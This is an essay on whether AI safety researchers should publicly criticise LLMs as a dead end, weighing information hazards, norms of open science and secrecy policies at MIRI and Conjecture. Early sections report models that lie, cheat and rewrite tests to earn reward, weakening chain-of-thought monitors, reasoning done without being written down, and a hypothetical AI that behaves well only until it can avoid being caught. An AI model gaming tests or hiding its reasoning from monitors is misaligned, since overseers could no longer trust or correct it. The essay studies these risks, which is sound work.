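Whether replacing LLMs is bad also depends on how safe they are. In 2023, Christiano thought LLM agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent such as AutoGPT, a popular program that year, pursued a goal through steps a person would approve of, because the model predicted what a person would do at each step. Designers could divide a task among several fairly weak models that communicated in ordinary language, instead of training one very complex model to do everything. People could then see what each part was doing and intervene, and a weaker model would be less able to deceive them.

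He was also too optimistic in thinking that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't want, such as rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes it. Byrnes (2025) notes in *Foom & Doom 2* that by mid-2025, heavy users of reasoning models were reporting that the models lied and cheated more than earlier LLMs. Byrnes blames training that rewards a model for succeeding at a task regardless of how it does so.

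Agents that reason in words still have a safety advantage. A second AI system can read the reasoning and raise an alarm if, for example, the agent writes that it will hide a mistake. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a unique but fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

The advantage is shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their findings come from tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on leading models before their release. Developers rely on monitoring partly because they cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and agents failed to do so in recent incidents, including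 one during the institute's own testing.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) may help explain the trend. Models that predict text better, and models with certain changes to their architecture, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Some of the loss seems to come from improvements that make LLMs more capable, so it would probably continue even if critics said nothing. It is therefore fairer to compare the successor with the LLMs that would exist when it arrived, which may be harder to monitor than today's.

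Some successors would be worse still. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight of AI could break down. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state, without writing anything down, will become the norm. If they do, one of the best sources of oversight will disappear. A critic who says LLMs fail because they have to think in words is recommending this change. LeCun's world models also predict in an internal code. He argues that they would be easier to control, because designers could require every plan to obey fixed limits, but a person could not simply read how the system had arrived at a plan.

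### The successor Byrnes expects

Byrnes thinks the successor will be much more dangerous than today's LLMs because it will not learn by imitation. During pre-training, an LLM learns to write what people would write in a given situation, so it picks up their ordinary decency along with their skills. In his invented example, an untrained network has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of solving a hard math problem. Pre-training raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and training on automatically checked answers to 30%. Pre-training accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten, so he thinks LLMs owe nearly all their ability to imitation.

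Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn from rewards, as people do, rather than by copying anyone. If such an AI watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that people who queue get ice cream, but not that it should wait its turn. Most people want to follow the custom because evolution gave them social drives. An AI would have only the drives its programmers wrote into its reward function, the code that scores its behaviour, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to write there. A reward function that punishes bad behaviour also rewards an AI for not getting caught. He therefore expects such an AI to behave well only until it has the chance to behave badly.

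Byrnes also expects this kind of AI to arrive suddenly. He guesses that training it will take a thousandth of the computing power used to train the LLMs of 2022. He thinks it will take at most about 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, and at most about two years to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more.

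This would defeat most plans for regulation. Governments can watch a few companies with enormous data centres, but Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train the successor. Restricting the small experiments and public papers that lead up to it would be almost as hard. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, he notes, but it spread anyway before a court struck down the restriction. He thinks deliberate caution could gain months at best, and only if one group was far ahead and kept its methods secret.

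If Byrnes is right, none of the lost time is regained. A correction that brings the successor forward by a year removes a year of preparation, and the period after the successor appears is still two years or less. This is the row with a share of zero in the table of lost and regained days, where the result is −10 however much a later day is worth. Even here, delay has one drawback, because each year adds to the stock of chips that an AI could take over, though Byrnes expects there to be plenty in any case.

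His numbers are guesses, and other researchers dispute them. One reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card. This objection holds only if an AI needs as many connections as a brain, and nobody knows whether it does. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, expects a worse version of the new AI to appear before a fully capable one, and thinks developers will probably use LLMs as a component of it. He also expects many safety methods to carry over, including training on human preferences, studying a network's internal workings, and restricting what an untrusted AI can do.

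If Greenblatt is right, the successor's arrival would be more like the gradual progress in Christiano's calculation. Safety researchers could then study weak early versions and regain some of the lost time. Neither Greenblatt nor Byrnes can point to a close precedent, because no earlier change of paradigm has involved a system anywhere near human ability.

Staying with LLMs might not avoid Byrnes's problem either. He thinks LLMs will not become AGI. If they did, he thinks it would probably be through more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would remove what makes them fairly safe now. He also expects that an LLM capable enough to count as AGI would invent the more dangerous kind of AGI. A critic who agrees with him should still worry about timing, but has no safe paradigm to steer people back to.

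### A successor without goals

A better paradigm could also be safer. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and is one of Korbak's co-authors, thinks the main danger comes from building agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, and from training them to imitate or please people. In 2025 he proposed an approach called Scientist AI and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

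Scientist AI would have two parts. The first would produce many possible explanations of what it observes and estimate how likely each one is. The second would answer questions by weighing those explanations. Asked whether a medicine will work, for example, it might estimate a 70% chance. It would not try to bring about any particular answer, and where the evidence was thin, its answers would reflect that uncertainty.

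Such a system could also check what other AI agents do. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and another program would block the action if that chance was too high. Nobody would have to trust the agent's own account of its reasoning, so the check might still work if written reasoning stopped being a reliable guide. But the estimates would need to be good in situations that nobody has seen before.

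A correction could help this approach if it persuaded researchers that training ever more capable agents is a mistake. A safety-minded critic would then have good reason to speak, because her listeners would be moving towards something safer. But she can't be sure they would, because a laboratory that accepts her objections to LLMs may still prefer an agent that does paid work to a system that only answers questions. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to do that, and better predictions would make the resulting agent more capable.

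The fourth premise is therefore less certain than the 70% it had in the original illustration. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 35% chance that the successor will be more dangerous and arrive suddenly, a 35% chance that it will be more dangerous but arrive gradually, and a 30% chance that it will be safer. If the premise is true in the first case, has an even chance in the second and is false in the third, its probability is about 53%. With the lower estimates for the first two premises, the chance that all five hold falls from about 0.8% to 0.6%. The four cases differ much more than that average suggests:

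| Successor compared with LLMs | Arrival | What happens if it comes sooner | Does premise 4 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Gradual | It can replace LLMs before they become dangerous, and people have time to test it | No |
| Safer | Sudden | It may still replace dangerous LLMs, but developers have little time to confirm that it is safe; less spare computing power makes the jump smaller | Probably not |
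| More dangerous | Gradual | People lose time now but get some back later, and can study weak versions first | Only if the share that comes back times the value of a later day is below 1 |
| More dangerous | Sudden | People lose preparation time and get almost none of it back | Yes, if someone would have used the time to prepare for this kind of AI |

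## What the norms of open criticism ask of a critic

The fifth premise of the argument for silence is that a correction does less good than harm. The good may include what the critic learns as well as what her listeners learn, because publishing her reasons is the best way to find out whether she is right. Philosophers and sociologists of science have written a great deal about this benefit, though most defend a right to criticise more clearly than a duty to do so.

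### A right or a duty

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued against silencing any opinion, because people lose the chance to correct an error if the opinion is true, and the clearer understanding that comes from seeing it refuted if it is false. They lose just as much when a critic silences herself, but Mill was arguing against coercion by governments and public opinion, so he defends her right to speak without requiring her to use it. He comes closest to a duty to speak when he says that people with a secure income have no excuse for hiding their views merely to avoid being disliked.

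A safety-minded critic has a different motive, since she fears what others will do with her opinion. In the next chapter, Mill allows for this fear in one kind of case. He thinks a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. An essay about LLMs is more like the newspaper, because acting on it takes months or years, and others can answer it in the meantime.

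In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described the rules that scientists enforce on one another through praise and blame. One rule, which he called "communism", is that discoveries belong to everyone and the discoverer can claim only the credit. Merton's example of someone who broke it is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left important results unpublished. People admired Cavendish's genius, but the novelist Aldous Huxley thought such a man "selfish and anti-social". According to Merton, scientists condemn anyone who suppresses a discovery, even for innocent reasons.

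This duty to speak is real, but it applies to findings. A critic has a finding if she has measured how LLMs fail, but not if she only suspects that they will. Merton also wrote before the atomic bomb, and he later added a note that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work. Another of his rules, organised scepticism, requires scientists to judge claims by evidence and logic. It binds the scientific community as a whole, so no individual has to dispute every claim she doubts.

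The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science progressed through criticism. No number of successes can prove a theory, but a failed prediction can refute it, so he wanted scientists to propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. In a 1981 lecture on intellectual responsibility, he said that people have a duty to look for their own mistakes and welcome correction, and that criticism should give specific reasons why a specific claim seems false. Popper's duty therefore falls mainly on whoever holds a theory. A safety-minded critic who believes that LLMs will fail also holds a theory, and announcing it without reasons does little to help others find mistakes in it.

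The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), asked what makes criticism work. She set four conditions:

- Researchers have public places in which to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- The community changes its beliefs in response to criticism.
- Its members share public standards for judging claims, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Nobody wins an argument through power or by excluding people who disagree.

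Longino says members of the community must attend to criticism that bears on their goals and must not arbitrarily exclude anyone's point of view. AI companies that never publish their failed experiments make her conditions harder to meet, and so do critics who never publish their reasons. But she does not say that everyone with an objection must voice it.

### A verdict that nobody can check

The first premise of the argument for silence is that the critic knows the paradigm will not produce dangerous AI. Mill would have doubted that she can know this if she has kept her reasons to herself. He argued that people may trust an opinion when others have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed, but may not assume it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. A critic who withholds her reasons because she is sure they are correct prevents others from finding mistakes she might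 have missed.

Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. Minsky and Papert's theorems about simple perceptrons fall under that exception, but the case against LLMs consists entirely of claims that informed people disagree about.

Thinking harder alone is a poor substitute for criticism from others. Longino points out that evidence supports a theory only together with background assumptions, and Eigi (2012) adds in *Two Millian Arguments* that people typically cannot see their own assumptions. Suppose an LLM reads a textbook and still cannot solve the exercises. A critic who assumes that real learning must change a model's weights will conclude that the paradigm has failed, while someone who assumes that a model can also learn by taking good notes will conclude that it needs practice in taking them. They may not notice these assumptions until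 they argue with each other.

LeCun put his calculation about accumulating errors on his slides, so other people could find its hidden assumption, that an LLM never recovers from a mistake, and compare it with what later models did. A critic who kept the same calculation private might still believe it, because nobody else could have checked it.

An invented example shows how much a critic could learn by showing her case against LLMs to the field's best researchers. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the case is sound, and that it has an 80% chance of surviving their criticism if it is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her confidence will then rise to 64% if the case survives and fall to 16% if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If she keeps quiet, she stays at 40% and has to decide whether to withhold her ideas without knowing whether they would have survived.

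She could reply that she doesn't need to publish her reasons because events will test her verdict. Byrnes has said that an LLM founding and running a billion-dollar company, for example, would prove him wrong, and anyone can watch for that. But the result may come too late to be useful. Mill also thought that experience alone corrects few mistakes, because people have to discuss what it means. When Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus and Yudkowsky drew nearly opposite conclusions from the proof.

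She could also show her reasons to a few trusted colleagues. Mill described a similar arrangement in the Catholic Church, which let selected clergy read heretical books to answer them but kept the books from ordinary believers. He granted that this gave the clergy some of the benefits of debate, but he thought nobody in his own day could stop such books from spreading. Trusted colleagues may also share the critic's assumptions and so miss the same mistakes.

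The critic most needs other people to test the reasons behind her verdict, but those reasons are also more useful to capability researchers than the verdict alone. The more of them she hides, the less other people can test, and the less justified she is in the confidence that led her to hide them.

A critic who withholds her criticism can at least publish her reasons for doing so, as Byrnes and Ruthenis did, and let others criticise those. Mill argued that people can be as wrong about whether an opinion is useful as about whether it is true. But he also doubted that anyone could settle whether an opinion is useful while refusing to discuss whether it is true. That is a serious problem here, because the danger of saying that LLMs are a dead end depends largely on whether they are one.

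### When inquiry does harm

Nearly everyone accepts some limit on inquiry. Kitcher (*Unacceptable Images* and later chapters of the same 2001 book) imagines research showing that broccoli, bananas and bluefish, cooked in the right combination, explode with more force than an atomic bomb. Even people with great faith in science would agree the researchers should stop.

His main argument concerns a less obvious case, research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some desirable role. He thinks researchers should refrain when several conditions hold together:

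- Results that seem to count against the group would revive old prejudices and make its members' lives worse, while results in its favour would hardly help them.
- The evidence will probably be indecisive.
- People are so inclined to believe the worst that they will treat indecisive evidence as near proof.

Under these conditions, the research can be expected to harm the group without benefiting it. Kitcher argues that the duty to protect people who are already worse off would then outweigh any duty to seek the truth. He still opposes banning the research, because many people would assume that officials were hiding an unwelcome fact. In doubtful cases, he favors free inquiry.

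Corrections addressed to AI researchers do not meet Kitcher's conditions. A correction can do good, for example by helping safety researchers prepare, and a mistaken correction may delay dangerous AI. Researchers also seem to underrate criticism, since a failed replication does little to change what they cite. The conditions fit the general public better, since a legislator may treat "LLMs are a dead end" as near proof that AI is harmless.

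A critic might reply that nobody should give free inquiry the benefit of the doubt when human extinction is possible. She may find Kitcher's rule too permissive, since he did not have such high stakes in mind. But high stakes do not automatically favour silence, because extinction could also result from safety researchers being unprepared for the next paradigm if it arrives while nearly all of them are preparing for LLMs.

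Eigi reports that the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin objected to Kitcher's argument on the grounds that conscientious scientists who avoid a sensitive subject leave it to people with fewer scruples. Kitcher answered that sometimes nobody else would take the subject up, and that conscientious scientists could still expose bad work. His first answer does not apply to the LLM dispute, because LeCun, who is not worried about extinction, already tells large audiences that LLMs are a dead end. If safety-minded critics say nothing, the public will hear this criticism mainly from people who see little to fear.

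Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", writes that the best response to such a hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. He also warns that secrecy attracts attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A critic who announces that she knows what LLMs lack, but won't say what it is, runs a small risk of drawing attention to it in the same way. Sometimes the hazard comes from telling people only part of the truth, and then the remedy is to tell them more. For example, a critic who says that LLMs will fail can add that the danger from AI will remain.

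### Whether a correction helps everyone catch up

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that AI would probably advance faster, but only modestly, if developers published more of their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He worried more that this would bring competitors closer together. Suppose the leading developer has a working system and needs another six months to install safety controls. With a year's lead, it can wait and still be first. If a less careful rival is one month behind, waiting means giving up the lead. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one.

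If a critic publishes a method for building the successor to LLMs, every developer receives it on the same day, and companies that lead in LLMs may lose much of their advantage. That is a reason for caution however many years the method might save developers. She could preserve one laboratory's lead by telling only that laboratory, but she would have to trust it to use the lead to work on safety. If she says only that LLMs will fail, competitors learn too little to catch up.

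Bostrom judged other kinds of openness more favourably. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good. Openness about what AI systems can do might intensify the race, but it would help governments and other outsiders prepare. He also suggested people can be more open while advanced AI is still far away, because most of what they publish will have spread anyway by the time it matters. A critic can therefore speak more freely if they expect the next paradigm in thirty years rather than three.

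### Telling people where not to look

Kitcher and Bostrom were mostly concerned with discoveries, from which people learn something new about the world or how to do something. A verdict that a paradigm is mistaken only rules out one approach, and how much that helps researchers depends on how many others remain. If exactly one of twenty equally promising paradigms is right, ruling out a wrong one raises the chance that each of the others is right from 5% to 5.3%. If there are only two, ruling out the wrong one identifies the right one. Arguments about hazardous discoveries therefore apply fully to proposing an alternative, often to giving reasons for the verdict, and only weakly to the verdict alone in a field with many untried ideas.

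During the Second World War, physicists who withheld a discovery also left a rival's mistake uncorrected. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a nuclear reactor. Fermi wanted to publish the measurement but, at Szilard's urging, agreed not to. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that it would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the Germans, who had other difficulties.

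The graphite case is a better argument for withholding than anything in the LLM dispute. Fermi and Szilard had a measurement that colleagues inside the project could check, and they knew which rival they wanted to keep it from. A critic of LLMs usually has a disputed argument and few people to check it. If she withheld it, she would also be keeping it from the safety researchers she wants to help.

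### Silence, evasion and false praise

A critic can keep her opinion to herself, give a misleading impression of it when asked, or promote a paradigm she believes is a dead end. The last two carry a danger that Bostrom calls a norm hazard. Norms of truthfulness are valuable but fragile, and people may destroy them by making convenient exceptions for themselves. The critic's role determines what counts as a misleading impression.

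Suppose a journal asks a critic to review a paper claiming that a new training method lets LLMs reason about any subject. She thinks LLMs are a dead end, and she has noticed that the test questions appear in the training data. She need not tell the editor what she thinks of the paradigm, because the editor asked whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. But she must report the problem with the test questions. If she leaves it out to keep the field busy with LLMs, the editor will believe that she found no such fault. Nominating the paper for a prize would be worse, since she would be using her reputation to steer people toward research she thinks is useless. If she cannot review the paper honestly without revealing too much, she can decline.

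At a conference, a critic might think of a question that would expose the main weakness in a talk about scaling. Nobody has asked for her view, so she misleads no one by staying silent. If the speaker then asks whether she expects LLMs to become AGI, she can say she would rather not discuss it, but "I see no reason why not" would be a lie. She could also mislead the audience without saying anything false, by eagerly asking how soon a model ten times larger will be ready. Even an honest refusal may reveal her view if she answers every question except the ones about LLMs. To keep her view private, she would have to routinely refuse questions like this, including when her answer would be harmless.

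An adviser to a funder has much less freedom to stay silent. If a foundation pays her to advise it on how to spend $50 million on AI research, and she never mentions her main doubt about LLMs, it will reasonably assume she has no such doubt. She can tell the foundation that there is a subject she won't advise on, or she can resign. If she recommends LLMs because she expects them to fail, she is using the foundation's money for a purpose it never agreed to.

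Her plan could also backfire. If there is only a 40% chance that LLMs are a dead end, the $50 million is more likely to support the dangerous paradigm than to keep money away from it. A critic who stays silent does not take this risk, because she does not redirect any money. The same risk counts against Ruthenis's proposal to encourage scaling, although he explained his motive in public and so deceived nobody.

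Most people think lying is sometimes right, for instance to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. But the person who tells that lie knows what the murderer wants and what will probably happen if he gets it. A critic who lies about LLMs relies on a chain of five doubtful premises, and she deceives colleagues who may not want to harm anyone.

### What silence costs other people

If critics praised LLMs for strategic reasons and this became known, people would have less reason to believe safety researchers. Suppose that 90% of the experts who think LLMs will lead to AGI say so when asked, and that 10% of those who doubt it say the same out of politeness or caution. A listener who starts out 50% confident that an expert thinks LLMs will lead to AGI should become 90% confident after hearing the expert say so. Now suppose half of the doubters always say so, to keep other researchers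 working on LLMs. The share of doubters who say so rises from 10% to 55%, and the listener should become only 62% confident.

Distrust could easily spread to other subjects. Safety researchers ask governments to act on dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate, so they depend on people believing they mean what they say. Silence would probably do less damage than praise, particularly if the critic has said she is withholding something. Byrnes's readers, for example, know they have not heard his full case and can allow for that. A critic later found to have kept quiet as an adviser or reviewer could not say that people had known she was withholding something.

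Governments may also regulate the wrong thing. The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Byrnes guesses that training the successor to LLMs will take a thousandth as much computation as training the LLMs of 2022, which would be about 1/4,000 of the threshold. Legislators who expect danger only from enormous training runs would have no reason to look for it in such a model. Investors can make a related mistake by paying a price for an LLM company that makes sense only if the company is going to build AGI.

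A critic's silence may do the most harm among safety researchers. Suppose 950 of them are preparing for dangerous LLMs and 50 for a different paradigm. A critic then persuades 5% of the larger group to switch, so the smaller group grows to about 98. If the speed of research is again proportional to the square root of the number of people, preparation for the other paradigm goes 40% faster and preparation for LLMs 2.5% slower. The switch is worthwhile if the critic has more than about a 6% chance of being right. This assumes that a given percentage gain in speed is equally valuable in both groups, and that people can do useful work on a kind of AI that does not exist yet. If they cannot, the benefit is much smaller. But it would have to be very small to justify Byrnes's reluctance to persuade safety researchers, because so few of them are working on the alternative.

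Someone who gives special weight to people alive today should count another benefit of superintelligence arriving sooner, which partly offsets the greater risk. Bostrom notes that nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, and superintelligence might save many of those lives if it turned out well. He adds that this matters much less to someone who cares equally about all future generations, for whom avoiding extinction comes first.

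If the other four premises are true, a 40% chance that the fifth is also true seems more reasonable than the 60% used in the illustrative calculation. In that case the critic is right about LLMs, which is when safety researchers and governments have the most to gain from hearing her. Using 40% lowers the chance that all five premises hold from about 0.6% to 0.4%. The right figure would be higher if she offered a working design of the successor, and lower if she warned that LLMs will fail and the danger will remain.

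## What a critic can say short of everything

A critic chooses what to disclose, whom to tell and when. She could announce that LLMs will fail, give her reasons only to safety researchers, and keep any idea for a successor private until someone else publishes it. These choices affect the risk more than whether she speaks at all.

### Content, audience and timing

The table shows what each audience could do with each kind of content.

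| Content | Safety researchers | Officials and the public | One laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Can prepare for another paradigm | Can look for danger outside LLMs, if she adds that the danger remains | Has heard it before |
| Reasons | Can find her mistakes | Can rarely judge them, and every laboratory reads them too | Can use them as a list of things to fix |
| Untested alternative | Can start studying its dangers | Will probably ignore it unless she is famous | Can test it privately |
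| Alternative with a successful experiment | Can study a real system, but a leak would be serious | Every laboratory can copy it at once | Gains a head start, which is safe only if it is careful |

A critic can keep most of the benefit by publishing her verdict with a warning and sharing her reasons with a few safety researchers. Most of the risk is in the bottom row, because a successful experiment ends the search for a successor. Suppose 50 ideas look equally promising, only one works, and a laboratory needs two months to test each. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will take 51 months on average to find the right one. If a critic proposes another idea that doesn't work, the search takes a month longer on average. If she publishes an experiment showing which idea works, the laboratory needs only two months to repeat it. An untested proposal is dangerous mainly when it is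 correct and nobody else would have thought of it.

The critic can't take back what she publishes, so waiting keeps her options open. Byrnes suggests that if an idea is true and researchers are bound to find it on the way to AGI, a safety researcher can work on something else until they publish it, and then discuss it freely. If the idea is wrong, little has been lost by keeping it private. But waiting also leaves safety researchers less time to prepare, which matters most if the next paradigm arrives suddenly. The critic might therefore tell them years before she tells anyone else.

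### What MIRI kept to itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried withholding an alternative. Its researchers thought that AI built like today's systems would be too opaque to make safe. Some were looking for a replacement for gradient descent, which trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the decision to keep most research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

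The research aimed at "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity. At ten he was as confused about it as the best mathematicians of 1700, who could not have explained what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. By twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and he was no longer confused. He wanted similarly clear concepts for what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

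Such concepts might help only with safety, as interval arithmetic helps only with accuracy. A computer using interval arithmetic works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If the side of a square is between 3 and 3.1 metres, its area is between 9 and 9.61 square metres. The user knows how wrong the answer could be, but the calculation is no faster. Or the concepts might be more like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what an insight would lead to, so he favoured waiting before releasing one, possibly for a very long time. A critic who understands why LLMs fail also has difficulty predicting what that insight would lead to.

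He had another reason for secrecy that did not depend on any idea being dangerous. MIRI's researchers had noticed they were avoiding thoughts that might turn out to help capability research. In closed meetings they could have the idea first and decide later whether to publish it. MIRI therefore expected secrecy to speed up its work, even though it would get less outside criticism and have a harder time recruiting and raising money.

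After the first year, MIRI called its progress "steady and significant", though slower than it wanted. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

Secrecy may not have caused the failure. Most ambitious research fails, and MIRI was just as pessimistic about the approaches other groups published. But outsiders could not help work out which explanation was right, and another team could now spend years on the same approach without knowing that it had failed. In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms hide dead ends from their rivals. MIRI announced that it had reached a dead end, but did not tell its allies enough for them to avoid it.

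MIRI later concluded that alignment research everywhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In 2024 its main aim became persuading governments to halt frontier AI development, and its communications strategy was to describe the danger bluntly to officials and the public. It also wanted to keep debating with technical experts, as a way of "putting ourselves on trial". A safety-minded critic can likewise give blunt warnings and debate the danger without explaining how to build anything.

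### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is more detailed. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, labels each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Employees may discuss a private one with certain groups, such as another safety organisation. Anyone who deliberately leaks information loses their job.

Conjecture limits the number of people who know a secret because each additional person makes a leak more likely, even if everyone is reliable. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 keep them is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. That chance rises to 74% if each employee's chance is 99%, and falls to 4% if it is 90%.

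The policy lists five things that employees should presume to be hazardous. Three are code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. The other two involve techniques already in the literature. Employees should not reveal that Conjecture uses one of these to speed up training, or even that it is interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the technique.

The same applies to a critic who recommends a neglected idea from an old paper. Byrnes thinks somebody has probably already proposed the right successor to LLMs and that nobody listened. An unknown person who repeats the proposal does no harm, but if a leading scientist endorses it in a conference speech, researchers may take it up even though the speech contains no new information.

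Conjecture also wants its employees to be honest about having secrets. If someone asks directly, they should say that they follow a policy of withholding some information and explain why. But the company also advises them to avoid hinting that hazardous information exists, usually by talking about other work instead. An employee could find it hard to do both.

### The case against secrecy

A year later, Beren (2023), a researcher who had worked at Conjecture, argued in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* that secrecy was doing more harm than good. Beren describes people who believed their ideas were dangerous and so never tested them or searched the literature properly. The ideas Beren eventually heard had often been public for years, with mixed results. Beren adds that people gain status by hinting at a powerful secret, and that nobody can show the secret is worthless.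 This is one person's experience, and Beren doesn't count how often it happened.

Beren would call an idea hazardous only with strong evidence on four points:

- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at a leading conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field doesn't already know about it.
- It has no use for safety.

A verdict on LLMs fails the first two tests, so Beren's rule would let a critic publish it, along with any reasons that help safety researchers prepare. An alternative to LLMs that she had shown to work at scale could pass all four tests. Byrnes objects to the second test because the first pieces of a new paradigm may not work at all. If the world had aeroplanes but no rockets, a recipe for rocket fuel would not improve any aeroplane, but it would still bring rockets closer. He worries most about little-known neuroscientists whose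 models of the brain do nothing impressive yet.

Soares took a position between secrecy and openness in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. He considered it some of the most useful safety work, but understanding how a network works may also show people how to improve it. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, so it could stay open and grow, but would have to go private before it made a decisive difference to safety. He suggested that a group of researchers from different organisations share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to stop people from publishing direct capability research.

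One reader answered that interpretability depends more on software tools than on a single insight, and that these tools improve when thousands of people use and complain about them. This reader would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if every developer could then look inside their own models. Another reader had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved a language model, both from the same laboratory.

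Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, wants people to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. Leake argues that capability researchers are more numerous and better funded, so nearly any idea helps them more than it helps safety, and that spreading an already public idea can also do harm because many people who could use it haven't noticed it yet. Leake would prefer researchers to share ideas privately with people they trust, but admits that no system for this exists and advises them to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. Leake does welcome posts that show capability researchers why their plans for making AI safe won't work, an exception that would cover what some critics want to publish.

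A reader replied that capability researchers seemed to outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one. If the two groups are equally able, capability work would go less than 10% faster even if every safety researcher switched to it. If silence halved the speed of safety research, that loss would far outweigh the capability speedup it prevented. The halving is an assumption, but safety research probably does suffer more from secrecy, since a small field has fewer people to discover the same thing independently.

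Another reader offered training on human preferences as a possible counterexample. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it let OpenAI turn a strange text predictor into a popular product. The first reader doubted that this was a good example. The arithmetic works for ordinary research, where each person contributes a little. It would fail if one researcher found the missing idea for a new paradigm, which is the case that worries Byrnes.

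### Ten people who know the same secret

Even careful people will release too much if any one of them can release it alone. Suppose ten critics know the same unpublished alternative, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to disclose. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one discloses it is 65%. With *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of disclosure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

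Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The person who most overestimates the benefit decides for everybody, so the problem can arise even when no one is selfish. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War.

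Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Share the reasoning.** The ten critics can compare their evidence and may come to agree. This is harder with hazardous information, because sharing it may be the very act in dispute.
- **Allow for the curse.** Each critic can ask what the disclosure would be worth if she were the only one in favour. In one of their models, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With four people, each should wait until the estimate is above zero by as much as a typical error.
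- **Defer to the group.** The critics can follow an existing rule or take a vote. If disclosure needed six votes out of ten, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce it to 10%. A critic who doesn't know who the others are can imagine how they would vote.

Rules that give everyone a veto create the opposite problem. Conjecture makes a private project public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. If ten members each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful release, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it.

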